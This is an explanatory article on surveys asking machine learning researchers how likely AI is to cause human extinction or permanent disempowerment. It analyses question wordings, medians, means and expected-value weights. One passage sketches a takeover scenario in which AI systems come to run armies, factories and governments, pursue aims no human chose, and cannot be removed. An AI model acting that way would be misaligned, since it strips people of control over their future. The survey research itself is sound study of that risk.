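# Machine learning researchers' probabilities of human extinction or disempowerment from AI

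## What the surveys asked, and whom

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has repeatedly asked people who publish machine learning research how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer has stayed near 5%. Many respondents give 10% or more (38% to 51% in 2023, depending on the question's wording), and a minority give far higher numbers.

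### The survey and its respondents

These answers come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, ran in four waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Much of the questionnaire is about when machines will be able to fold laundry, write a bestselling novel or prove publishable theorems, and a small part is about extinction. Each wave reuses nearly all the earlier questions so that the team can compare answers over time. Grace (2022) wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the 2022 wave was "as similar to the 2016 one as practical", apart from a couple of additions. The fullest account of the 2022 and 2023 waves is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund,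 two grant-makers that also support work on reducing risks from AI, paid for the research.

AI Impacts selects experts by where they publish rather than by reputation. It writes individually to people who published at any of a list of venues in a recent year. The list consists mainly of conferences, because most machine learning research appears there rather than in journals. Through 2022 it included two of the most prestigious, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (JMLR), which brought in a wider range of specialties. The respondents therefore write technical papers about AI, but few study its long-run risks for a living, and the survey does not select them for skill at forecasting.

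The respondent counts below are those in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a summary page for the whole series.

| Wave | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors who published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 | 738 |
| 2023 | Authors who published at any of six venues in 2022 | 2,778 |
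| 2024 | Authors at top AI venues | 1,580 |

For the 2023 wave, the team collected about 21,800 authors' names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 1,607 failed, which left 18,459 people the team could reach. Of these, 2,778 responded, a rate of 15%, compared with 17% in 2022. The 2016 rate was somewhat higher than the 2023 one, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Grace wrote in October 2025. The results could mislead if the researchers who didn't respond hold different views. To limit that risk, in 2023 the team offered participants $50 and described the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress".

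To keep the questionnaire short, the survey software shows most questions to a random subset of respondents, anywhere from 5% to 50% of them. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024, preprint) gave larger subsets to questions that they considered more important or that gained more from a bigger sample. One question in that survey of 2,778 people received 655 answers, mainly because the software never showed it to most of them. Because the subsets are random, each should resemble the full group of respondents. Random assignment also makes it possible to test the effect of wording. If two groups receive different wordings of the same question and their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is the likely cause.

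### The five-outcome question

Two questions in the ESPAI concern outcomes as bad as extinction. The older one, in use since 2016, depends on the concept of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is an advantage, as with sitting on a jury. They should also consider only whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them, so HLMI could exist while most people still went to their jobs.

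Respondents assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and consider how positive or negative they expect its overall impact on humanity to be "in the long run". They then assign probabilities, adding to 100%, to five kinds of impact. The best is "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the survey's example, and the worst is "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Between them are "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad".

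A respondent might put 20% on the best category, then 30%, 25% and 20% on the next three, and 5% on the worst. That last number is a conditional probability, meaning how likely an extremely bad result is if HLMI arrives. It doesn't indicate whether or when the respondent expects HLMI to arrive, and someone who considers HLMI a fantasy can still answer. The worst category also covers more than its example, human extinction. A respondent could include a permanent worldwide tyranny, or any other future that seemed terrible enough, even if humanity survived.

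### The extinction-or-disempowerment question

In 2022 AI Impacts added a more direct question, partly to learn what respondents had in mind when they put probability on "extremely bad". Each of its three versions begins "What probability do you put on" and names the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differ in the cause they name and in whether they include a time limit.

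| Version | Cause | Time limit | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | "future AI advances causing" | None | 1,321 |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" | None | 661 |
| 100 years | "future AI advances causing" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 |

The any-cause and loss-of-control versions date from 2022, when only 149 and 162 people answered them. The 100-year version was new in 2023. That year, each respondent who reached the question was randomly shown one version, with about half seeing the any-cause wording and about a quarter seeing each of the others. Nearly everyone had already answered the five-outcome question, so each person who finished the survey gave two separate judgments about outcomes this severe. Respondents typed in a number rather than choosing from ranges.

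The any-cause version covers every way AI might bring about the outcome. It would include a terrorist group using an AI system to design a virus that permanently ended civilisation. That case fits the loss-of-control version poorly, because the system does what its users want, while the loss-of-control version covers cases in which people cannot direct or stop the systems they have built. The time limit matters most to researchers who think HLMI is far away. Someone who expects it in 150 years could consistently give a high answer to the any-cause version and an answer close to zero to the 100-year version.

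Any catastrophe from loss of control is also a catastrophe from AI, and any catastrophe within 100 years is also a catastrophe at some time. A consistent person who saw all three versions of the question would therefore never give the any-cause version a lower number than either of the others. No respondent sees all three, so this check applies only to groups. Grace's *FAQ* uses the same reasoning to argue that if one group puts at least 5% on the outcome within a century and another puts at least 5% on it from loss of control, then the researchers as a whole presumably put at least 5% on it at any time and from any cause.

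The relation between the two main questions takes a little more arithmetic, because the direct question does not assume HLMI. Write H for the arrival of HLMI and E for extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI. Then

P(E) = P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given no H) × P(no H).

A researcher might give HLMI an 80% chance of ever existing, E a 10% chance if it does, and E a 1% chance from weaker AI if it doesn't. That researcher's answer to the any-cause version should be 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.20, or 8.2%. Their answer for "extremely bad" in the five-outcome question should be at least 10%, because that question is conditional on HLMI existing and its worst category includes disasters besides E. Anyone who considers HLMI more dangerous than weaker AI should likewise give a higher number in the five-outcome question. People filling in a questionnaire in a quarter of an hour may not reason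 this way, and a lower number in the five-outcome question would suggest that they hadn't.

### Extinction and disempowerment

Extinction means that no humans remain alive. Disempowerment, as the question uses the term, means that humans survive but have permanently and severely lost power over their own future. For example, AI systems might come to run the world's armies, factories and governments, pursue aims no human chose, and be too capable for anyone to remove. Billions of people might live on, perhaps in comfort, but with no say in any large decision and no prospect of regaining one. Elsewhere in the ESPAI, respondents rate how much concern various scenarios deserve. In one milder scenario, badly aimed AI systems gain great power and people come to have a smaller part in decisions. That scenario alone would not meet the question's standard, because the loss is not necessarily permanent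 or severe.

AI Impacts deliberately combined extinction and disempowerment in one question. The *FAQ* explains that the team wanted to cover futures that amount to the end of humanity, whether or not everyone dies. But a respondent's single number does not show how much of it is for extinction. An answer of 5% may mean 4% extinction and 1% disempowerment, or the reverse. Grace lists this among the survey's real weaknesses. She notes that some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their comments, and that researchers in conversation often seem more worried about other things, which is some evidence that literal extinction makes up a small part of the total. She adds that the word "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does. Reports that shorten the result to "a 5% chance of extinction" therefore overstate it, because the 5% also covers disempowerment.

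### What kind of number a respondent gives

The probabilities are personal degrees of belief. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting fires among thousands of similar houses, but researchers have no record of past civilisations that built high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from which to count catastrophes. A researcher who answers 5% is about as confident of the outcome as of drawing the one black ball from an urn of twenty. Two researchers who know the same facts may answer 1% and 40% without either having made a calculation error.

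The usual way to judge such beliefs is to take many events to which a person gave a 5% chance and check whether about one in twenty happened. This works for rain or elections but helps little with an event that can happen at most once. For such an event, one can only examine how the same people, or the same methods, perform on questions whose answers become known. Grace and colleagues warn that AI experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", because knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to forecast its effects on society. They still defend asking researchers, arguing that familiarity with the technology puts them in a good position to make educated guesses.

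AI Impacts increased its number of respondents from 738 to 2,778, which gave a more precise estimate of what researchers believe but did not directly show whether they are right. A median of 5% means that the middle response was a 5% probability, not that 5% of researchers expect a catastrophe.

Summaries of the answers use three terms. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. The right tail is the minority of answers far above the median, which pull the mean upward. If nine people answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 30 and 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. If the last person had said 40%, the mean would drop to about 10%, but the median would still be 5%.

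Several other kinds of evidence bear on how far to trust these numbers. Experiments have varied the wording of such questions and the accompanying examples to see how much the answers change. Other surveys ask AI researchers what worries them, or whether they agree with a statement about catastrophe, without asking for a probability. Forecasting tournaments have put similar questions to superforecasters, people selected for their strong record in forecasting short-run world events. There are also polls of AI safety specialists, AI company staff and the general public.

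## Answers to the direct question about extinction or disempowerment

In October 2023, 2,637 researchers, or 95% of everyone who took the survey, answered one of the three versions of the extinction-or-disempowerment question. Grace and colleagues discarded only two answers, which were below 0% or above 100%. The table's counts and shares come from their journal article, and its medians and means come from AI Impacts' results page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

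| Version | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In every group, at least half the respondents gave the outcome a chance of 5% or more. The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

The journal article describes the last column as "greater than 10%" in the text but as "10% or higher" in a chart caption. The difference matters when many people answer exactly 10%. Only "10% or higher" fits the loss-of-control results, because the median answer in that group was exactly 10%. If 51% had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too.

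### The range from 38% to 51%

Summaries of the survey often give these shares as a single range. In the abstract of their preprint, Grace and colleagues report that 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These figures are the lowest and highest of four separate results, not a margin of error around one. Three of the results are the shares in the table, which run from 41.2% to 51.4% before rounding. The fourth, 37.8%, is the share of respondents who put at least 10% on the worst category in the five-outcome question, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

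For the direct question alone, the range therefore starts at 41%. The five-outcome question has the lowest share, which is odd because it would have the highest if respondents were consistent and considered HLMI more dangerous than weaker AI.

### Why the narrower version drew higher answers

The table contains another inconsistency. The any-cause group had a lower median, a lower mean and a smaller share of answers at 10% or more than the loss-of-control group, even though loss of control is one of the causes that the any-cause version covers.

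The team had found the same medians, 5% and 10%, a year earlier. Grace called the loss-of-control figure "weirdly more" than the other. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual had contradicted themselves, but random assignment should have given the two groups similar views.

The gap may be due to chance, since one of two random groups of researchers may happen to contain more worried people. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) offers this as one of two explanations, and it was reasonable when the groups had only 149 and 162 respondents. But if chance were the only cause, the gap should tend to shrink as the groups grow, and it should be as likely to reverse as to recur.

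The 2023 groups were about nine and four times as large, and the gap recurred in the same direction. Its size can be compared with what chance would produce. The preprint gives the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of how widely they spread around the mean, as 23 points for the any-cause version and 26 for loss of control. The standard error of the gap between the two means, which is roughly how far the gap would vary from one random draw of respondents to another, is then

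√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2 points.

The observed gap was 3.2 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. If the two wordings drew the same answers on average, chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, less than once in a hundred surveys. The 2022 gap was in the same direction, at 4.8 points with a standard error of 2.7 points, but is weak evidence alone. Chance could account for part of the difference but is a poor explanation for all of it.

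Rounding may also explain why the medians differ. People who have to name a rough probability tend to choose round numbers, so many answers are 5% or 10% and few are in between. Grace noted in 2022 that the median was "quite near the divide" between those two values, where a few people's answers can move it from one to the other.

Changing a small share of the 2023 answers would have moved the medians. Of the 661 people who answered the loss-of-control version, 340 gave 10% or more and 321 gave less. If ten people who answered 10% had answered 5% instead, 331 answers would have been below 10%, and so would the median. In the any-cause group, about 40 of the 1,321 respondents would have had to move from 5% to 10% to raise the median to 10%.

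The loss-of-control median is twice the any-cause median, but the mean is only about a fifth higher, and the share of answers at 10% or more is higher by about four percentage points. Clustering would produce this pattern, because it would exaggerate the difference between medians more than the difference in measures that don't depend on a single middle answer. It doesn't explain why the loss-of-control group came out higher at all, since rounding could as easily have favoured the other group, so the small underlying difference must have some other source.

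The wording may be that source. AI Impacts' other suggestion in 2022 was the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it matches a familiar picture. With the any-cause version, respondents have to think of their own route from AI to catastrophe, and those who can't easily think of one may give a low number. The loss-of-control version includes the start of a route, in which people build systems they can't control, and respondents can easily imagine the rest.

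The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a similar effect among professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group for the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though its event was a special case of the first group's.

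If a vivid mechanism raises the answers, the gap should persist in large samples, and a restriction that adds no story, such as a time limit, should not raise them in the same way. Both hold in the 2023 data. The 100-year version differs from the any-cause version only in its deadline, and its mean was 1.8 points lower. This is the right direction, since a deadline cannot raise the probability, though chance could account for a difference of that size. The inconsistency appears only where the wording names a cause, and respondents who generally overlooked that one outcome includes another would not obviously produce that pattern.

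The explanation makes other predictions that the survey was not designed to test. If the same person saw both versions side by side, the gap should shrink or vanish, because many people would notice that one event includes the other. Naming another cause, such as a virus that terrorists design with AI, might also produce higher estimates than the any-cause version. The gap should be smaller among researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, since they already have several possible causes in mind.

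Some respondents may also have missed that the any-cause version includes the loss-of-control version. "Future AI advances causing" extinction could suggest that the technology itself does the damage, while "human inability to control" AI puts the failure on people. A researcher who blames people rather than technology could then give the loss-of-control version a higher probability without contradiction, because they understood the any-cause version more narrowly than the team intended. AI Impacts has refined its questions by interviewing people as they talk through their answers, and such interviews could show how common this reading is.

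The loss-of-control wording seems to raise answers by a few points on average, and clustering in the answers probably explains why that increase doubles the median. It is unclear which group's answers should be corrected. The 5% median is too low if respondents asked about any cause overlooked routes they would have taken seriously once reminded, and the 10% median is too high if naming loss of control made the catastrophe seem more plausible. A fair summary of the median is 5% to 10%, depending on the wording.

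### What follows from combining the versions

At least half of the respondents to each of the three versions of the question gave a probability of 5% or more. A 5% chance within a century, or from loss of control alone, implies at least a 5% chance at any time and from any cause, so the three results support one another at that level. AI Impacts can therefore base its main finding on thousands of answers, rather than only the 1,321 to the any-cause version.

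The same argument applied to 10% conflicts with the data. At least half of the loss-of-control group gave 10% or more, so the median for any cause should also be at least 10% if researchers were consistent across the two wordings. But the group asked about any cause gave a median of 5%. This is the one place where the data show that researchers, as a group, were inconsistent. AI Impacts claims only "at least 5%", which the answers to all three versions support without this inference.

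The 5%, 10% and 5% cannot be added together because the three versions of the question overlap. For example, a catastrophe in 2080 that resulted from losing control of AI would fall under all three.

If respondents are consistent, subtracting their mean probability of a catastrophe in the next 100 years from their mean for any time gives the mean probability of one after that. In 2023 the difference was 1.8 percentage points (16.2% minus 14.4%), which would place almost nine-tenths of the expected risk within a century. That is plausible because the survey's combined forecast was a 50% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047, leaving most of the century for its effects to appear. But the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, so the true value could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 4 points.

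The same subtraction also gives an impossible result elsewhere in the table. Subtracting the loss-of-control mean from the any-cause mean should leave the probability of catastrophes from every other cause, including deliberate misuse, but it gives minus 3.2 percentage points. The survey therefore can't show how researchers divide the risk between AI that escapes control and AI that people use to do harm.

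Subtracting the median probability for the next 100 years from the median for any time does not show how much risk researchers expect after those 100 years, even if each person's answers are consistent. Suppose three people give probabilities of 0%, 5% and 10% for the next 100 years, and 4%, 5% and 20% for any time. Both medians are 5%, but the first person puts 4 percentage points of risk after the 100 years, and the third puts 10 there, as much as before. The equal medians of 5% in the 2023 survey are therefore not evidence that researchers think the danger will pass by the 2120s.

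### How much of the probability is for literal extinction

These calculations do not separate extinction from permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges, based partly on respondents' comments, that literal extinction may be a small part of the total.

The comments come from optional text boxes shown to a random subset of respondents. In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts placed two of these boxes after the five-outcome question, one for remarks on how the respondent had interpreted it and one for the considerations that had mattered most. After reading some of the comments, the team noticed that "a number of respondents" mentioned outcomes in the "similarly bad or disempowering" category, but it gives no count. People who comment may differ from those who don't, and a researcher who writes about disempowerment may still put some probability on extinction. The comments are good evidence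 that some respondents had outcomes other than extinction in mind, but weak evidence about how much of the total those outcomes make up.

Comparing answers to the direct question and the five-outcome question helps clarify what respondents meant by "extremely bad". Grace added the direct wording in 2022 because the degree of badness in the older question "seemed ambiguous in retrospect". A respondent who put 5% on "extremely bad" might have been thinking of mass unemployment or a long economic crisis. If most had meant something like that, answers should have fallen sharply once the question specified extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, but they did not. Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents imagined may therefore have involved extinction or comparable disempowerment. The comparison does not show how respondents divided their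 probability between those two outcomes.

Researchers may also differ in how they divide their probabilities between extinction and disempowerment, so even knowing the average share assigned to extinction would not be enough to calculate the median probability of extinction.

Extinction is one part of "extinction or disempowerment", so a consistent person's probability of extinction cannot exceed their combined probability. However, a group of researchers asked separately about extinction might not give lower answers. The loss-of-control version also described only part of a broader outcome, yet it drew higher answers than the question about the whole. Asking each respondent to divide a single total between extinction and disempowerment would be more reliable, because the part could not exceed the whole.

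Press coverage often omits disempowerment. Gizmodo, a technology news site, captioned a chart from the 2023 survey by saying that some researchers saw at least a 10% chance of people being "unable to control AI systems causing human extinction". The caption closely follows the loss-of-control version of the question but assigns the whole probability to extinction. A respondent who put 9% on permanent disempowerment and only 1% on extinction would be among the researchers it describes.

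## Expected outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad

The five-outcome question has respondents divide 100% among good, neutral and bad results, so it can distinguish views that the direct question can't. For example, two researchers may both put 5% on extinction or disempowerment, but one may expect a wonderful future otherwise and the other a dreary one.

### Müller and Bostrom's poll of four groups

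Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a poll with nearly the same question, which they ran in 2012 and 2013, before the first ESPAI. Both were then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival. They also mention a poll, published in 1973, in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked computer scientists about the risk of machines taking over human affairs. About half called the risk "negligible" and most of the rest called it "substantial". Michie asked only about the danger, while Müller and Bostrom also asked about good outcomes.

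Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a lower bar than the ESPAI's definition. They labelled the worst outcome "existential catastrophe", while the ESPAI gives human extinction as an example of its worst outcome. The table shows each group's mean answers.

| Group | Responses | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
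|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
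| All | 170 of about 549 | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom's best-known result is the 31% probability that respondents overall gave to the two bad outcomes combined, which they round to "about one in three" in their abstract. That total depends heavily on whom they asked. The two conference groups, which supplied 115 of the 170 responses, gave 35% and 36%, compared with 19% for the Greek association and 21% for the most-cited authors. The difference is proportionally larger for "extremely bad" alone, with averages of about 22% for the conference participants and 7% for everyone else, weighting each group by its number of responses.

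Müller and Bostrom describe this as a gap between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. That description fits the philosophy conference, where most participants did no technical work, but it fits the general intelligence conferences poorly, because Müller and Bostrom report that the vast majority of people there did technical work. The people there stood out for their commitment to building general AI and their expectation that it would surpass the human level. Their median probability that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of HLMI was 90%, compared with 50% among the most-cited authors. Anyone who expects that has reason to expect extreme results, good or bad. The general intelligence group put 52% on the two extremes together, compared with 28% for the most-cited authors, and was also more hopeful about extremely good outcomes.

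Recruitment may also explain some of the gap. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so those participants knew who was asking, and they responded at much higher rates. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference and a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not responded and got three more answers, but they compared only the dates these people gave for HLMI, so the comparison does not show whether nonrespondents expected better or worse outcomes. The groups were also small. Among the 29 most-cited authors, changing one person's answer for "extremely bad" from 0% to 100% would have raised the mean by more than three percentage points.

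### The 2023 results

In 2023, AI Impacts asked every respondent the five-outcome question, and 2,704 of the 2,778 answered, far more than in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The means and medians below are from AI Impacts' results page.

| Outcome | Mean | Median | Mean minus median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 23% | 10% | 13 |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% | 4 |
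| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% | 1 |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% | 3 |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 9% | 5% | 4 |
| Total | 100% | 75% | 25 |

On average, these researchers gave good outcomes a 52% probability, bad ones 27% and roughly neutral ones 21%. A year earlier, the probability for bad outcomes was 31%, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). Among Müller and Bostrom's groups, the 2023 respondents most resemble the most-cited authors, who gave a mean of 8% to the worst outcome and 20% to the best. The comparison is loose because that group had only 29 people and the older poll defined HLMI differently, but it suggests that the 18% in the older poll came largely from the conference participants and was not typical of technical researchers.

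The means add to 100 because each of the 2,704 people gave five numbers that add to 100. The medians don't have to add to 100, because each median is the middle answer for one outcome, and the person who gave it may be nowhere near the middle for the other four. For example, if three people answer 70/20/10/0/0, 10/30/30/20/10 and 5/10/20/30/35, from best outcome to worst, their medians are 10, 20, 20, 20 and 10, which add to 80.

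In the 2023 data, every median is below its mean, so the medians add to 75 rather than 100. More than half of the 25-point gap comes from "extremely good", where a minority of very hopeful researchers pull the mean to more than twice the median. A minority of high answers also raises the mean for catastrophe, but by fewer points. The medians also add to 75 in a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues that used the same five outcomes. Grace and colleagues quote them as 20, 27, 16, 10 and 2.

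The median column does not describe a typical researcher. Someone who answered 10/25/20/15/5 would have left a quarter of the probability unassigned, and the software would have rejected the answer. A reader also cannot add 10 and 25 and report that the median researcher gives good outcomes a 35% chance. Finding that median requires adding each person's two good categories and then taking the median of the totals.

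### Net optimists and net pessimists

Grace and colleagues also compared the probabilities each respondent gave to good and bad outcomes. They call the 68.3% who considered good outcomes more likely net optimists, and those who considered bad outcomes more likely net pessimists. Respondents who gave the two equal probability are neither.

Net optimists and net pessimists overlap considerably in the outcomes they consider possible. Among the net optimists, 48.4% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 58.6% of the net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

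Most of the 57.8% of respondents who put at least 5% on extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, were net optimists, meaning they expected HLMI to turn out well. Net optimists made up 68.3% of the sample, and 48.4% of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%, which comes to about 33% of all respondents. Among the other respondents, about 78% gave such outcomes at least 5%, but they were a much smaller group.

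A respondent is a net optimist if she gives good outcomes a higher total probability than bad ones, so she can be one and still see a substantial chance of an extremely bad outcome. Suppose a hypothetical respondent answers 30/30/20/12/8, in percentages from extremely good to extremely bad. She is a net optimist because she gives good outcomes 60% and bad ones 20%. That 20% includes 8% for an extremely bad outcome, which is more than the median respondent gives. In principle, a net optimist could put 49% on extinction and 51% on flourishing.

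In a short post on the survey, AI Impacts says that there are few confident optimists or pessimists and that high hopes and dire concerns usually go together. "Usually" is a little strong if a dire concern means giving the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, since just over half of the net optimists gave it less than that. The word fits better if any nonzero probability counts, since 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. Headlines saying that researchers are mostly optimistic and that most of them see a real chance of catastrophe can both be accurate reports of the same answers.

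### Why the answers do not give one expected value

Since the five probabilities add to 100%, it is tempting to boil them down to a single verdict on whether HLMI is a good bet. The usual tool is expected value. One assigns each outcome a number for how good or bad it would be, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds the results:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ + p₅v₅.

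The survey gives probabilities (p) but not values (v). Its labels only rank the outcomes, and respondents were not asked whether "extremely bad" is twice as bad as "on balance bad" or a thousand times as bad.

The choice of weights can change whether a respondent's overall expectation comes out good or bad. The table applies two sets of weights to the invented respondent. Both give "more or less neutral" a weight of zero, and they differ only in the weight on the worst outcome.

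| Outcome | Her probability | Evenly spaced weights | Weights that treat extinction as far worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 30% | +2 | +2 |
| On balance good | 30% | +1 | +1 |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| On balance bad | 12% | −1 | −1 |
| Extremely bad | 8% | −2 | −20 |
| Expected value | | +0.62 | −0.82 |

The evenly spaced weights take the labels at face value, with "extremely bad" as far below neutral as "extremely good" is above it. One argument for the heavier weight on "extremely bad" is that the question's examples are not equally far from neutral. Human extinction is about as bad as an outcome can get, because it is permanent and rules out every later generation. "Rapid growth in human flourishing" is very good but falls well short of the best imaginable future, and people who missed it once might still achieve it later.

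For this respondent, the expected value changes sign when the worst outcome is weighted −9.75, almost five times as bad as the best outcome is good. The same calculation works for the whole sample using the mean probabilities, because if everyone shares the same weights, the average of their expected values equals the expected value of the average probabilities. The evenly spaced weights then give +0.39 and the steeper ones −1.23. The sign changes when the worst outcome is weighted about −6.3, and plenty of people would choose a weight for extinction on either side of that.

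Taking the long-run future seriously can also support optimism. Someone who expects a flourishing civilisation to last for thousands of years might raise the weight on the best outcome to +20 as well. The respondent's expected value then becomes +4.58, because she considers the best outcome almost four times as likely as the worst. This disagreement is about ethics, so a larger survey of machine learning researchers would not resolve it.

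Dividing respondents into net optimists and net pessimists also relies on weights, though less visibly. It counts both good outcomes as +1 and both bad ones as −1, so a percentage point on extinction counts the same as one on a mild disappointment. A respondent who answered 2/45/33/5/15 would be a net optimist, with 47% on good outcomes and 20% on bad, despite considering an outcome like extinction more than seven times as likely as great flourishing. Grace and colleagues needed weights even to order respondents from most to least hopeful in a chart of individual answers.

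Agreeing on the expected value of HLMI would also not settle what to do about AI. Someone can think HLMI has a positive expected value and still want to delay it by some years if that would cut the chance of disaster from 8% to 4%. The survey gives some evidence that researchers think this way. AI Impacts asked 675 randomly chosen respondents what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of these, 38% chose a faster rate than the current one, 35% a slower rate and 27% the current rate. About 68% of them should be net optimists, as in the full sample, so at least 30% of researchers must be net optimists who did not choose faster progress.

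### How the format affects the answers

Respondents who doubted that HLMI will ever exist had to answer as if it would. Such doubt was not rare in the older poll, where almost 18% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" when Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. Assuming HLMI also leaves open how and when it arrives. The prospects may be very different if companies racing one another build it within a few years than if it follows a century of safety research, and each respondent has to average over such cases.

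The five labelled boxes may matter more. People who divide probability among listed categories tend to drift towards an even split, which is 20% each for five boxes. Psychologists call this partition dependence. Someone who has never thought about the long-run effects of HLMI might put a few points in every box because the boxes are there, and the points in the last one would count towards human extinction. The 2023 survey had only one mandatory question, apparently this one, and Grace and colleagues suggest that is why everyone who saw it answered. A person who typed 20 in all five boxes to mean "I have no idea" would be among the 38% who gave extremely bad outcomes at least 10%.

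Some of the data count against a strong layout effect. More than a third of respondents left at least one of the two extreme boxes at zero, so the layout did not force people to fill in every box. Four of the five means were between 18% and 29%, but this does not establish that respondents were pulled towards 20%, because individual answers far from 20% can still average close to it. For example, the mean for "extremely good" was 23%, though half the respondents gave that outcome 10% or less.

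When asked directly for a single probability, the same researchers gave higher numbers, with means of 14% to 19% depending on the version of the question, compared with 9% for the "extremely bad" box. This suggests that the boxes did not inflate the probability of catastrophe, because if they had, the direct answers should have been lower.

Partition dependence could explain why the direct question drew higher answers. The direct question in effect offers two possibilities, that the catastrophe happens or that it doesn't, so an even split is 50%, compared with 20% across five outcomes. A pull towards 50% would raise a small probability more than a pull towards 20%. The requirement that the five answers add to 100 may also widen the gap, because respondents have to take each point they give to extinction from another outcome, which the direct question doesn't require.

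The order of the questions is another possible explanation. AI Impacts explains that the direct question came near the end of the survey, after respondents had spent some time thinking about what AI might do. But only about half of them had rated a list of worrying scenarios, such as AI-made misinformation and engineered viruses, before they reached the five boxes. Respondents were assigned that list at random, so comparing the two halves would show whether thinking about specific dangers raises the probability they give to "extremely bad". Testing the effect of the boxes would take a new experiment, in which some respondents see "extremely bad" divided into one box for extinction and another for permanent disempowerment. If they gave the two boxes together a clearly higher probability than the single box gets now, the layout would explain part of the answer.

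## How individual answers are spread, and which average to report

Very different sets of answers can have the same median of 5%. To show the individual answers behind the 2022 median, AI Impacts charted each respondent's answer to the five-outcome question as a column, sorted by the probability they gave to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Some respondents gave that outcome 0%, and others gave it 50% or more.

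### From zero to near certainty

According to AI Impacts, 25% of respondents in 2022 gave the worst outcome a probability of 0%, and 48% gave it at least 10%. The chart shows that 9% gave it at least 50%. The two middle rows of the table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| Probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, 2022 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| Above 0% but below 10% | 27% |
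| 10% or more but below 50% | 39% |
| 50% or more | 9% |

Almost three-quarters of these researchers gave an extremely bad outcome either a 0% chance or at least a 10% chance. The other 27% answered in between, where the median lies. Some of the zeros may be tiny probabilities that people rounded down, but AI Impacts points out that this would not change the median and would barely change the mean.

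In Grace and colleagues' 2023 results, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of 5% or more, and 38% gave it 10% or more. About 20% therefore answered from 5% up to just under 10%, and most of them presumably typed exactly 5. These answers run from about the 42nd percentile to the 62nd, so they include the median. For the median to fall below 5%, about 210 of the 2,704 respondents would have had to lower their answers to less than 5%.

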